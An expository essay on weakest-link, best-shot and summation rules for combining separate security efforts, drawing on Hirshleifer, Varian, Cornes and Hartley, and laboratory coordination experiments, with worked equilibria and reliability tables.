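# Weakest-link, best-shot and summation in security: when one breach is enough and when damage adds up

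## Three ways that separate efforts combine into shared protection

The safety of a group often depends on work that its members do separately. Households each maintain part of a flood wall, allied states each pay for their own forces, and the administrators of a computer network each look after their own machines. Economists who study such cases ask whether the group's protection depends on the sum of these efforts (summation), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out this scheme in 1983. Researchers have since applied it to counter-terrorism, power grids and computer security, where it helps explain why some attackers need only one success while others must succeed repeatedly. The same question now arises for attacks by AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step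 tasks with little human direction.

### The island, the missile and the city walls

Hirshleifer's best-known example is Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island whose citizens face a rising sea without a common government. In Brooks's retelling in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each citizen can build a dike along one stretch of the coast, but the sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody. If one citizen builds to three metres and a neighbour builds to one, the extra two metres keep out no water. Likewise, a convoy crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship.

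Hirshleifer used missile defence as an example of the opposite case. Several batteries around a city fire at one incoming nuclear missile, which will destroy the whole city if it gets through. One hit is enough, so the city's safety depends on the best shot. Asteroid defence works in much the same way. One successful interception protects everyone, according to *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), an article in Econ Focus, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The article's example of summation is reducing greenhouse gases, where one country's cuts help but cannot be enough if other countries keep polluting.

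In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates all three rules with the walls of a city. In the first case, the strength of a single wall depends on the total work of all the builders. In the second, the wall varies in height, and its lowest point decides whether the enemy gets in. In the third, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, as it would if an enemy had to cross them all. Varian was interested in software and computer systems, whose reliability depends on the effort of teams of programmers and administrators.

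Protection of this kind is a public good, which means that nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use of it leaves no less for the next. Missile defences that save a city protect the residents who paid nothing towards them as well as those who paid. People are therefore tempted to free ride, which means contributing little because other people's contributions protect them too. The strength of this temptation depends on how contributions combine. It is weaker in Anarchia, where a citizen who builds nothing is flooded along with everyone else.

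To predict what people will do in such a position, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Everybody driving on the left is one example, since a driver who alone switched to the right would soon crash, and everybody driving on the right is another. A situation can therefore have several equilibria, and some may be much worse than others for everyone.

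### The rules as formulas

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the individual contributors' efforts, and X the level of protection they share. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, the smallest effort. Hirshleifer called any such formula a "social composition function", which Sandler (2006) describes as stating how individual contributions to a public good combine to determine the overall level available. A plainer name is "aggregation rule".

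Suppose three people contribute efforts of 2, 5 and 8. The table shows the level of protection under each rule before and after one person adds one unit of effort.

| Rule | Formula | Efforts 2, 5, 8 | The 2 becomes 3 | The 5 becomes 6 | The 8 becomes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

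Suppose three people contribute 8, 5 and 2 units of effort. Under summation, an extra unit adds the same protection whoever supplies it. Under the weakest-link and best-shot rules, which count only the minimum and the maximum respectively, most extra work has no effect. An extra unit from the middle contributor, for example, changes neither. If the largest contributor stops, the sum falls from 15 to 7, the maximum falls from 8 to 5, and the minimum falls to zero. If the smallest contributor stops, the minimum also falls to zero, but the sum falls by only 2 and the maximum doesn't change. Group size also matters, because a new member can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum.

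The numbers 15, 2 and 8 alone are not enough to rank the three arrangements by safety, because even a dike of height 2 can easily hold back a tide of 1. Varian's model therefore has a separate step that turns the level of protection into a probability that the system works.

Few real cases match one formula exactly, and even Anarchia fits the weakest-link rule only under a restriction that usually goes unstated. Brooks points out that a worried citizen could build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. In Brooks's example, two people divide a square island down the middle, so each has two side-lengths of coast to protect. A citizen who wants independent protection must build three side-lengths instead of two. The neighbour can then use the inland dike as well, and needs only two more side-lengths to complete an enclosure.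 Together they build five side-lengths, whereas a joint dike around the island would have taken four. The formula still stands, but whether it applies depends on the layout of the defences. People who can build an internal wall can get out of a weakest-link arrangement, though some work is duplicated.

### Efforts and outcomes

Writers on security use the terms weakest-link, best-shot and summation to describe two different things: how the efforts of several defenders combine, and how the overall loss depends on which targets an attack breaches. Hausken (2007), in *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, makes a similar division in earlier research, between models in which each target has its own defender and models in which one defender protects the whole system.

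Missile defence involves only the question about people, because several batteries protect a single city. A company that owns a hundred servers faces only the question about targets. It pays for all of their security itself, so it cannot free ride on others, but it still needs to know how losing one server would affect the rest.

The citizens of Anarchia face both questions. Each decides how much to build, and a breach in any one stretch floods the whole island. The two questions are easy to confuse there because every stretch has exactly one builder, so both have the same answer. Suppose instead that the citizens who contribute 2 and 5 build one stretch together, the citizen who contributes 8 builds the other alone, and each unit of effort adds one unit of height. Efforts add up within a stretch, which gives heights of 7 and 8, but the stretches still combine by the weakest-link rule. The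 island's protection is therefore 7, compared with 2 if each citizen had built a separate stretch.

The three formulas can be applied to outcomes by scoring each server 1 if it withstands an attack and 0 if it falls. If three servers score 1, 1 and 0, the minimum is 0, so a weakest-link system has failed. The maximum is 1, so a best-shot system has survived. The sum is 2, so under summation the company has lost one server and kept the other two.

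What the servers hold determines which of these describes the company. If each stores a password that opens all the others, one breach is as bad as three. If each holds the records of different customers, the losses add up. If each holds a full copy of the same records, the company keeps its data as long as one copy survives. But for secrecy, the copies form a weakest-link system, because a thief needs to read only one. Hausken describes "multi-use" systems with this property, in which one user needs both of two components and another needs only one of them, so the same pair follows different rules for different people.

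Where losses add up, targets may also differ in value. Hausken calculates the expected damage to independent targets as v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …, where vᵢ is the value of target i and pᵢ is the probability that an attack on it succeeds. Hausken gives remote, self-sufficient sites and a country's various interests abroad as examples, but considers full independence less common in an interconnected world. An armed force is an intermediate case. If a country loses its army, the air force can bomb more heavily and the navy can retrain some of its people for work on land, so the country can still fight, but less well than before.

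Public opinion sometimes determines which rule applies, whatever the physical layout. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, observe that people often judge a government by its ability to stop every terrorist attack. They cite the Madrid train bombings of 2004, which happened three days before an election that the Spanish government had looked likely to win but lost. The deaths and injuries from separate bombings add up, so summation describes the harm to people. But if one successful attack can drive a government from office, its political survival follows the weakest-link rule.

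### Series and parallel systems

Engineers call two of these structures series and parallel systems. A series system works only if all of its components work. Hausken's (2002) examples are oil and gas pipelines, electricity transmission lines, and the security procedures for a valuable cargo that thieves could intercept at any of several places. A parallel system works if at least one component works, as with two bridges over the same river or two broadcasting stations that can each serve the public alone. Hausken's paper, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, combines the economic and engineering terms, treating the reliability of series, parallel and summation systems as a public good that requires some effort from the people throughout the system.

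Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, equate a weakest-link network with a series network and a best-shot network with a parallel one. They also combine the two types. In their example, a defender has to keep a path open across a chain of three weakest-link networks with two targets each and two best-shot networks with five targets each. An attacker can cut the path by destroying any one of the six weakest-link targets or all five targets in either best-shot network. The number of targets destroyed, out of sixteen, is therefore a poor guide to whether the path is still open, since it may survive four losses or be cut by one.

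The two vocabularies match only partly, because engineers traditionally worry about parts that wear out or break by chance. In *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*, Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025) define reliability as the probability that a component or system functions as intended for a specified period under given conditions. They argue that reliability measures assuming passive failure are insufficient against intelligent adversaries.

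Suppose three components fail independently with probabilities of 10, 20 and 50 per cent. In series, the system works only if all three work, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so it fails 64 per cent of the time. In parallel, it fails only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Now suppose the same percentages are the chances that an attack on each component succeeds, and the attacker can attack only one component, once. The attacker can defeat the series system half the time by choosing the third component, but cannot defeat the parallel system. Making the first component perfect cuts the series system's risk of chance failure from 64 to 60 per cent, but the attacker's chance of success stays at 50 per cent because the third component is still the best target.

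### The attacker's side

The attacker wins every target that the defender loses. If the defender holds two of three targets, its results are 1, 1 and 0, and the attacker's are 0, 0 and 1. The defender's minimum is 0 exactly when the attacker's maximum is 1. A system that is weakest-link for the defender is therefore best-shot for the attacker, who needs only one success. In a system that is best-shot for the defender, the attacker has to take every target because the defender needs to hold only one. Summation has no such reversal, because each further target counts for both sides, even if they value it differently.

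Arce and colleagues quote a famous statement of the asymmetry. In the 1980s, after the Irish Republican Army bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying but failed to kill her, it announced, "We only have to be lucky once." Kovenock and Roberson first solve the game for a system that fails if any one network is lost. They then use the symmetry to swap attacker and defender, so the same results cover a system that survives if any one network does.

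*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) extends the mirror image to groups on both sides. In its software example, the defenders follow the weakest-link rule because a virus that captures one program infects the whole system. The virus writers follow the best-shot rule because they all succeed if any one virus gets in. The same opponents can also switch roles. When terrorists attack a country, its intelligence agencies have to stop every plot. When the agencies hunt a hidden terrorist network, the terrorists have to protect every part of it, because one agency's discovery may expose the whole network.

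A name such as "weakest link" is thus ambiguous unless we specify whose link it is. The convention is to name the rule from the defender's side, which Arce and colleagues make explicit when they speak of a weakest-link network from the perspective of the target government. An attacker can defeat a weakest-link system by winning anywhere, but must win everywhere to defeat a best-shot system. The defender is whichever side has something to keep intact, so in the hunt for a hidden network, the terrorists are the defenders.

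## What people contribute voluntarily under each rule

Anarchia has no government that could order anyone to build, so all protection there is voluntary. In his 1983 article, Hirshleifer examined how much protection people would supply and how far it would fall short of the amount that would serve them best. He concluded that the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and larger under the best-shot rule.

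All three results can be derived from one example. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, consider citizens whose satisfaction equals their remaining income multiplied by the level of protection they share. Suppose each citizen has an income of 8 and a unit of effort costs 1. A citizen with 6 left and protection at level 3 has a satisfaction of 18, and would give up income at a rate of 6/3, or 2, per unit for a little more protection. In general, the value of a little more protection, per unit, is remaining income divided by the present level, so people value it most when they are well off and poorly protected.

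### The same citizens under three rules

Under summation, a citizen stops contributing when more protection is worth only what it costs, which happens when the income left equals the level of protection. With two citizens, this happens when each gives 2.67, leaving each with 5.33 and providing a total of 5.33. But neither has counted the benefit to the other, and another unit, which costs 1, would be worth 2 to them together. If each gave 4, the total would be 8 and each one's satisfaction would rise from 28.4 to 32. That is not an equilibrium, because a citizen whose neighbour gives 4 can raise their own satisfaction to 36 by giving only 2.

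The shortfall grows with the size of the group. Each of n such citizens gives 8/(n + 1), so the total is always below 8. The best total for the group, if all share the cost equally, is 4n. Ten citizens therefore give 7.3 in total when they should give 40.

On Anarchia, the same people are protected only to the height of the lowest stretch of dike. Suppose everybody else has built to a height of 3. A citizen who builds higher wastes the difference. A citizen who builds lower saves 1 per unit but loses protection worth 5/3 per unit, so matching the others is best. The same is true at every common height from 0 to 4, so each is a Nash equilibrium. At 4, the income left equals the level of protection and nobody wants more.

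The highest of these equilibria is also the best for the group, however many citizens there are. Raising the whole dike by one unit costs each citizen one unit and gives each citizen one unit of protection, so the height that is best for a citizen who weighs only their own costs and benefits is also best for everyone. Cornes and Hartley report that Hirshleifer thought this was the natural equilibrium to expect because everybody prefers it to the others.

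Under the best-shot rule, a citizen who expects nobody else to give contributes 4 and gets a satisfaction of 16. The others give nothing and each get 8 × 4 = 32. With two citizens, the efficient level is 8, where neither can be made better off without making the other worse off. Reaching it would take the contributor's entire income, so the contributor stops at 4 unless the other citizen shares the cost.

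| Rule | Two citizens: efficient level | Two citizens: voluntary level | Ten citizens: efficient level | Ten citizens: voluntary level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 8 | 5.3 | 40 | 7.3 |
| Weakest link | 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Best shot | 8 | 4 | 40 | 4 |

Voluntary effort by two citizens reaches 67 per cent of the efficient level under summation and 50 per cent under best shot. With ten citizens, it reaches 18 and 10 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule, voluntary effort can reach 100 per cent with either two or ten citizens, but it can also be zero.

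Under best shot, it also matters who contributes. Efficiency requires that only the citizen with the lowest costs contribute, because a second effort adds nothing and a more expensive one wastes money. Suppose one citizen pays 1 per unit and the other pays 1.5. If the lower-cost citizen contributes, the level is 4. If the higher-cost citizen instead spends half their income, the level is only 2.67, yet the lower-cost citizen gets a satisfaction of 21.3 by doing nothing and only 16 by taking over. This is also an equilibrium, because neither citizen gains by changing what they do. Both citizens may also wait, each hoping to free ride on the other.

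### When one member cannot keep up

The favourable result for the weakest link depends on people wanting roughly the same level of protection. Suppose two citizens have incomes of 4 and 12, and the poorer one would choose a dike of height 2 and the richer one a dike of height 6. The poorer citizen will not build above 2, so the equilibria run only from 0 to 2, far below the height the richer citizen wants.

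Hirshleifer's diagram, which he corrected in 1985, shows this situation. It plots one citizen's effort against the other's, with curves joining the combinations of effort that a citizen likes equally well. The original curves were bent where they should have been straight. If my neighbour's dike is already higher than mine, raising it further makes no difference to me, so my curve must run parallel to their axis. The correction did not change the conclusion. In the corrected diagram, the equilibrium is at the top of the range that both citizens accept, which would be 2 in the example. Between there and the richer citizen's preferred height of 6, one citizen can gain only at the other's expense, and the efficient height lies within that range.

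In the extreme case, one unwilling member can end the whole project. Brooks considers two neighbours, for one of whom even a very low dike is not worth its cost. The other, however worried, then has no reason to build along the shore either, so neither is protected unless an inland wall is affordable.

The richer citizen can get a higher dike by giving the poorer one money. If the citizen with an income of 12 gives the other 2, the incomes become 10 and 6, and the poorer citizen now wants a dike of height 3. The poorer citizen's satisfaction rises from 4 to 9, and the richer citizen's rises from 20 to 21 despite the gift. Under the weakest-link rule, then, self-interest alone can be a reason to subsidise the weakest member. Cornes and Hartley point to several papers by Vicary and Sandler on such transfers.

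Suppose instead that the richer citizen may build on the neighbour's stretch directly. Efforts on that stretch now add up, so free riding becomes tempting again. In one equilibrium the poorer citizen builds nothing, and the richer one builds both stretches to a height of 3. The island is safer than it was at a height of 2, and the poorer citizen's satisfaction rises to 12, but the richer citizen's falls from 20 to 18. A subsidy that people can take without doing any work themselves is therefore worse for the giver than one that leaves them responsible for their own link.

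An agreement in advance would avoid this. Brooks works out such a bargain for the joint dike around a square island. The keener neighbour would have paid for three sides to be independent. Under the bargain, that neighbour pays slightly less than that for a somewhat lower dike, and the other neighbour pays the rest of the cost of the four sides. The keener neighbour is no worse off and the other gains, but someone has to negotiate and enforce the shares.

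Under the best-shot rule, aid makes the stronger party stronger, whereas under the weakest-link rule it goes to whoever is holding the others back. Cornes and Hartley begin with two citizens who each have an income of 8. One contributes 4 and the other free rides, which gives them satisfactions of 16 and 32 respectively. If the contributor first gives 4 to the free rider instead, their incomes become 4 and 12. Only the richer citizen is then willing to act alone, and contributes 6. Satisfaction rises to 24 for the citizen who gave the money away and to 36 for the one who received it. The transfer also removes any doubt about who should act.

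### Between the extremes

Few groups depend entirely on one member. In the 1985 correction, Hirshleifer describes a family of intermediate rules in which the efforts are ranked from smallest to largest, multiplied by weights, and added up. Summation gives every effort a weight of 1, while the weakest-link rule gives the smallest effort a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, efforts of 2, 5 and 8 give a level of 2 + 2.5 + 2, or 6.5.

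Later writers have mostly preferred a smoother formula, which Cornes proposed for this purpose in 1993. In its simplest form it is the power mean:

X = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

One formula raises each effort to the power ρ (the Greek letter rho), averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary average, which is the sum divided by n. Values below 1 give more influence to small efforts, which economists call a weaker-link rule. Values above 1 give more influence to large efforts and produce a better-shot rule. The table shows the level for efforts of 2, 5 and 8, and how much it rises when one person adds one unit of effort.

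| ρ | Level for 2, 5, 8 | Gain if 2 becomes 3 | Gain if 5 becomes 6 | Gain if 8 becomes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The level is 2.2 at ρ = −10 and 7.2 at ρ = 10. It approaches the minimum of 2 as ρ falls further and the maximum of 8 as ρ rises further.

Cornes and Hartley prove that when ρ is below 1 and people with more income want more of everything, only one equilibrium has any protection. In the dike example, the range of equilibria from 0 to 4 therefore disappears as soon as the rule departs even slightly from the exact minimum.

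The surviving equilibrium is lower than the good one at 4. When n people make equal efforts, an extra unit from one of them raises the power mean by only 1/n, whatever the value of ρ. Each therefore stops when protection is worth n times its cost, which in the example means giving 8/(n + 1). Two citizens build to a height of 2.67 and ten citizens to 0.73, however close the rule comes to the pure weakest link. Each citizen gave the same amounts under summation. Cornes and Hartley show more generally that, among identical people who keep some income for themselves, the equilibrium approached in this way is worse for everyone than the best weakest-link equilibrium, and that it gets worse as the group grows.

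This seems to me a serious problem for the optimistic reading of Hirshleifer.

The advantage of the weakest link over summation depends on the assumption that effort above the minimum is worth nothing. If a slightly higher dike beside a low one keeps out even a little water, a citizen can cut back a little without reducing everyone's protection by the same amount, and so has less incentive to match the others.

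When ρ is above 1, there are usually several equilibria with different contributors. Cornes and Hartley show that, for citizens like those in the example, once ρ is at least 2, whenever two citizens contribute in equilibrium, there is also an equilibrium in which either one contributes alone and provides more protection than the two did together. For large enough ρ, only equilibria with a single contributor remain, and they are the same as under the pure best-shot rule. A weaker-link rule, by contrast, does not produce exactly the same behaviour as the pure weakest-link rule.

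Arce M. and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give a similar warning about weaker links, using small tables of payoffs. Two players can each give 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. In one table, a single unit from one player gives each player a benefit of 2, and two units from each give each player a benefit of 8. This game has seven equilibria. In some the players match each other, in others one gives nothing, and in others one gives 2 while the other gives 1, which they call "easy riding".

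They then raise the benefit of a lone unit from 2 to 3 and make further units add less, while leaving the benefit of full effort at 8. Only two equilibria remain. In each, one player gives a single unit and gains 1, while the other gives nothing and gains 3. Both would gain 4 if both gave 2 units, but either could then cut back to 1 unit and gain 4.5. One player therefore free rides again, although the smaller contribution still has more effect on the benefit than the larger. Arce M. and Sandler list protection against computer viruses among their examples of weaker links, because each user's precautions help the rest of the network even when some users take none.

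### Free riding in the laboratory

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports an early test of all three rules. The theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. In sequential games, where one player sees the other's contribution before choosing, the results strongly confirmed the theory under every rule. In sealed-bid games, where the players choose at the same time, they moved only part of the way towards the theoretical ideal. The difference makes sense, since a player who can see the other's contribution doesn't have to guess it.

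*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) later compared best shot with summation more closely. In each of 14 rounds, 126 students were randomly paired, and nobody met the same partner more than twice. Players bought units at 10 cents each. Acting alone, one player would have wanted 9 units and the other 8, while the efficient number was 17. One group played a summation game with simultaneous choices, another played it in sequence, and a third played a best-shot game in sequence. In all three games, if the players were selfish, one should have paid for everything and the other nothing.

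Over the last five rounds, 61 per cent of the best-shot games ended exactly as predicted, compared with 17 per cent of the sequential summation games and 1 per cent of the simultaneous ones. Players tended to share the cost under summation. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness. A player who dislikes an unequal result under summation has a fairer alternative that also leaves the disadvantaged player better off, whereas two people who split the work under best shot waste half of it.

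The experiment supports Hirshleifer's prediction about free riding better than the one about underprovision. In those last five rounds, the average level was 7.3 in the best-shot game, 6.6 in the sequential summation game and 7.2 in the simultaneous one. All were well short of 17, but the best-shot rule changed who contributed without making the average level any lower than in the summation games.

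### The difficulty of trusting everyone

Under the pure weakest-link rule, nobody gains by contributing less than the others, so the rule removes the temptation to free ride. But people still can't be sure that the others will do their part. Fear of contributing more than the others, and wasting the difference, can keep everyone's contribution low.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round the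 players learned the group's minimum.

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that in groups of 14 to 16, first choices varied widely and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the players had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, which removed the risk of choosing a high number. Immediately, 84 per cent chose 7, the highest effort, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did so. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent of the players reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

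Pairs behaved quite differently. When the same two people stayed together, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, choices showed no clear trend. Small numbers helped, and so did the chance to build trust with a particular partner.

With the same payoffs, choosing a high number requires far more trust in a large group than in a pair. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to pick one of the same two numbers. Choosing 1 earns 70 cents for certain. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and 10 cents if anyone does not, so it earns more on average only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50 per cent. With one partner, the player must be more than 50 per cent confident that the partner will choose 7. With 14 others who choose independently, the player must be more than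 95 per cent confident in each of them.

Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, report that Hirshleifer's optimism held up in experiments with two players and fairly well with three, but that contributions typically fell to the lowest level in larger groups. They tested whether letting one player choose publicly before the rest would help groups of four. Some groups did much better because the leader chose a high contribution and the others followed, but most still did badly. It made no difference whether the leader had volunteered or was picked at random. Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers, since a leader who starts low gives nobody a reason to contribute more.

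Other experimenters have had some success with communication before the game, a temporary increase in the reward for coordinating, and letting people choose whether to take part. Cartwright and colleagues note that such measures may be impractical in large groups, and that many work only if people can see everyone's contribution, not just the lowest. A citizen of Anarchia can walk around the island and inspect each stretch of dike, but contributors to an edited book may learn only that somebody is late.

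Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link group whose members each know their own cost of contributing but not anyone else's. There are again several equilibria, but even the best is inefficient, because a member with low costs cannot tell whether others will match a high contribution or it will be wasted. The favourable result for identical citizens therefore no longer holds, even if everyone expects the best equilibrium.

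Hirshleifer concluded from the 1983 analysis that the weakest-link rule would explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, since conditions come close to that rule when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. The laboratory groups that sank to the lowest effort may not contradict this, because their stakes were different. In the experiment, effort cost half as much as the protection it could bring. If it cost only a hundredth as much, a player would need just a 1 per cent chance that everyone else would make the effort. In a group of 15, that requires 72 per cent confidence in each of the others, compared with 95 per cent in the experiment. In a community of 101 people, it requires more than 95 per cent.

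## Varian's model of system reliability

Varian's model, first published in conference proceedings in 2003, uses the three factors that Varian thinks matter for computer systems: the cost of effort, the benefit of a working system and the chance of failure. It leaves out income, unlike Cornes and Hartley's model, in which citizens want more protection when they have more money.

Two agents, who may be people or firms, choose efforts x₁ and x₂. The aggregation rule F turns these efforts into one level of protection, and a function P turns that level into the probability that the system works. If agent i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ per unit of effort, the agent's expected payoff is

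P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

P rises with protection, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Agent i's benefit-cost ratio is vᵢ/cᵢ, and most of Varian's results depend on which agent has the highest or lowest ratio.

The three rules can apply to different jobs on the same piece of software. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) gives the example of a program whose correctness depends on the developer who introduces bugs (weakest link), whose vulnerability testing depends on the work of all the testers (summation), and whose design depends on the system architect (best shot).

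As an example, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). With no protection, the system is certain to fail. Each unit of protection cuts the remaining chance of failure by 63 per cent, to 37 per cent at level 1 and 14 per cent at level 2. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) uses the same formula for a network that an attacker can compromise by taking over its least protected node. Suppose agent 1 values a working system at 10, agent 2 values it at 4, and both pay 1 per unit of effort.

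### Who does the work

An agent working alone adds effort until the value of a little more equals its cost, so vP′(x) = c, where P′ is the rate at which reliability rises with protection. In the example this becomes ve^(−x) = 1, so x = ln v. Agent 1 would supply ln 10, or 2.30 units, and agent 2 would supply ln 4, or 1.39. The remaining chance of failure is c/v, which is 10 per cent for agent 1 and 25 per cent for agent 2.

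Under summation, each agent wants total effort to reach a personal target, no matter who supplies it. If agent 2 supplies 1.39, agent 1 adds the missing 0.92. The total is then 2.30, which is more than agent 2 wants, so agent 2 cuts back and agent 1 makes up the difference. This continues until agent 1 supplies everything. Reliability is 0.90, agent 1's payoff is 9 − 2.30 = 6.70, and agent 2 gets 3.60 without any effort. In general, the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio supplies all the effort. The agents can share it only when their ratios are equal, and then any split of the same total is an equilibrium.

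Free riding is this extreme because each unit of effort costs the same as the last. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a security game in which costs rise with the square of effort, so both players contribute. If effort x cost x²/2 in the worked example, agent 1 would supply 1.40 and agent 2 0.56, in proportion to their values. The first units would be worth their cost to each agent, whatever the other did.

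Under the weakest-link rule, agent 1 will match agent 2's effort up to 2.30, and agent 2 will match agent 1's up to 1.39. Any effort level from 0 to 1.39 is therefore an equilibrium if both agents choose it. At the highest of these, reliability is 0.75 and the payoffs are 6.11 for agent 1 and 1.61 for agent 2. The agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio sets this upper limit, however high the other's ratio is. Like Hirshleifer, Varian considers the highest equilibrium the likely outcome, though the experiments that Cartwright and colleagues describe cast doubt on this for larger groups.

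### What would be best for both

A planner who cared equally about both agents would maximise the sum of their payoffs,

P(F(x₁, x₂))(v₁ + v₂) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂

Under summation, the planner would assign all the work to the agent with the lowest cost and increase effort until (v₁ + v₂)P′ equals that cost. In the example, 14e^(−F) = 1, so the best total is ln 14, or 2.64, and reliability is 0.93. Voluntary effort falls short of this total because agent 1 ignores the benefit to agent 2.

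The agent with the higher cost may also end up doing the work. If agent 1's cost rises to 2 per unit, its benefit-cost ratio is 5, still above agent 2's ratio of 4, so agent 1 supplies ln 5, or 1.61 units, at a total cost of 3.22. Agent 2 could supply the same amount at half the cost but has no reason to.

Under the weakest-link rule, both agents have to work, so each extra unit of protection costs 2. The planner adds protection until 14e^(−x) = 2, so each agent provides ln 7, or about 1.95, units and reliability is 0.86. The best reliability under summation is higher, at 0.93, because protection costs less.

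Moving from the best equilibrium to the planner's choice raises the agents' combined payoff from 7.73 to 8.11 under the weakest-link rule, but only from 10.30 to 10.36 under summation. The weakest-link rule has the larger shortfall, the reverse of Hirshleifer's ranking, because the two agents value the system so differently. Under that rule, the move would raise agent 1's payoff by 0.51 but lower agent 2's from 1.61 to 1.48. Agent 1 could compensate agent 2 and still be better off, but agent 2 will refuse the change without some payment or penalty.

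### Adding more agents

If all the agents are identical, adding more of them does not change the system's reliability in equilibrium. With ten agents who each value the system at 10 and pay 1 per unit of effort, voluntary reliability is 0.90 under summation and at most 0.90 under the weakest-link rule, the same as with one agent. The best attainable reliability rises to 0.99 under summation, because ten agents benefit from work that one can do, but stays at 0.90 under the weakest-link rule, because every new beneficiary must also bear a cost.

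When members have different costs of effort, reliability depends on the size of the group. The member with the lowest cost determines reliability under summation, and the member with the highest cost determines it under the weakest-link rule. A larger group is likely to have a wider range of costs, so Varian concludes that larger systems are more reliable under summation and less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

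Suppose each agent values the system at 10 and has a cost between 1 and 5, with every value equally likely. The table shows average reliability, using the highest equilibrium for the weakest link.

| Number of agents | Summation: voluntary | Summation: best | Weakest link: voluntary | Weakest link: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

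Under the weakest-link rule, voluntary reliability depends on the highest cost in the group, which tends to rise as the group grows. The best attainable reliability depends on the average cost, which doesn't change systematically with group size, so the gap between the two widens. For a software company, this would mean that hiring another tester can only help, while hiring another programmer can make the product worse if the newcomer is less careful than everyone already there.

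### Is best shot the same as summation?

Varian says briefly that best shot is equivalent to summation, and that only the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio contributes. The planner's choice is the same under both rules, since the agent with the lowest cost should supply all the effort. The summation equilibrium is also an equilibrium under best shot, because if agent 1 supplies 2.30, agent 2 has no reason to contribute.

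But best shot has a second equilibrium in the example, in which agent 2 supplies 1.39 units and agent 1 supplies nothing. Agent 1's payoff is then 10 × 0.75 = 7.50. Its best alternative is to supply 2.30 units, which gives a payoff of 6.70, so it stays idle. With agent 1 idle, agent 2's best choice is 1.39. The agent who values reliability less does all the work, and reliability is 0.75 instead of 0.90.

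This would not be stable under summation, because agent 1 could add 0.92 units of effort to agent 2's 1.39 and get 9 − 0.92 = 8.08. Under best shot, adding 0.92 units would not raise reliability. Agent 1 would have to exceed 1.39 units on its own, and the extra reliability is not worth that much effort.

| Rule | Effort of agent 1 | Effort of agent 2 | Reliability | Payoff of agent 1 | Payoff of agent 2 | Best reliability |
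|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 6.70 | 3.60 | 0.93 |
| Weakest link (highest equilibrium) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 6.11 | 1.61 | 0.86 |
| Best shot, agent 1 works | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 6.70 | 3.60 | 0.93 |
| Best shot, agent 2 works | 0 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 7.50 | 1.61 | 0.93 |

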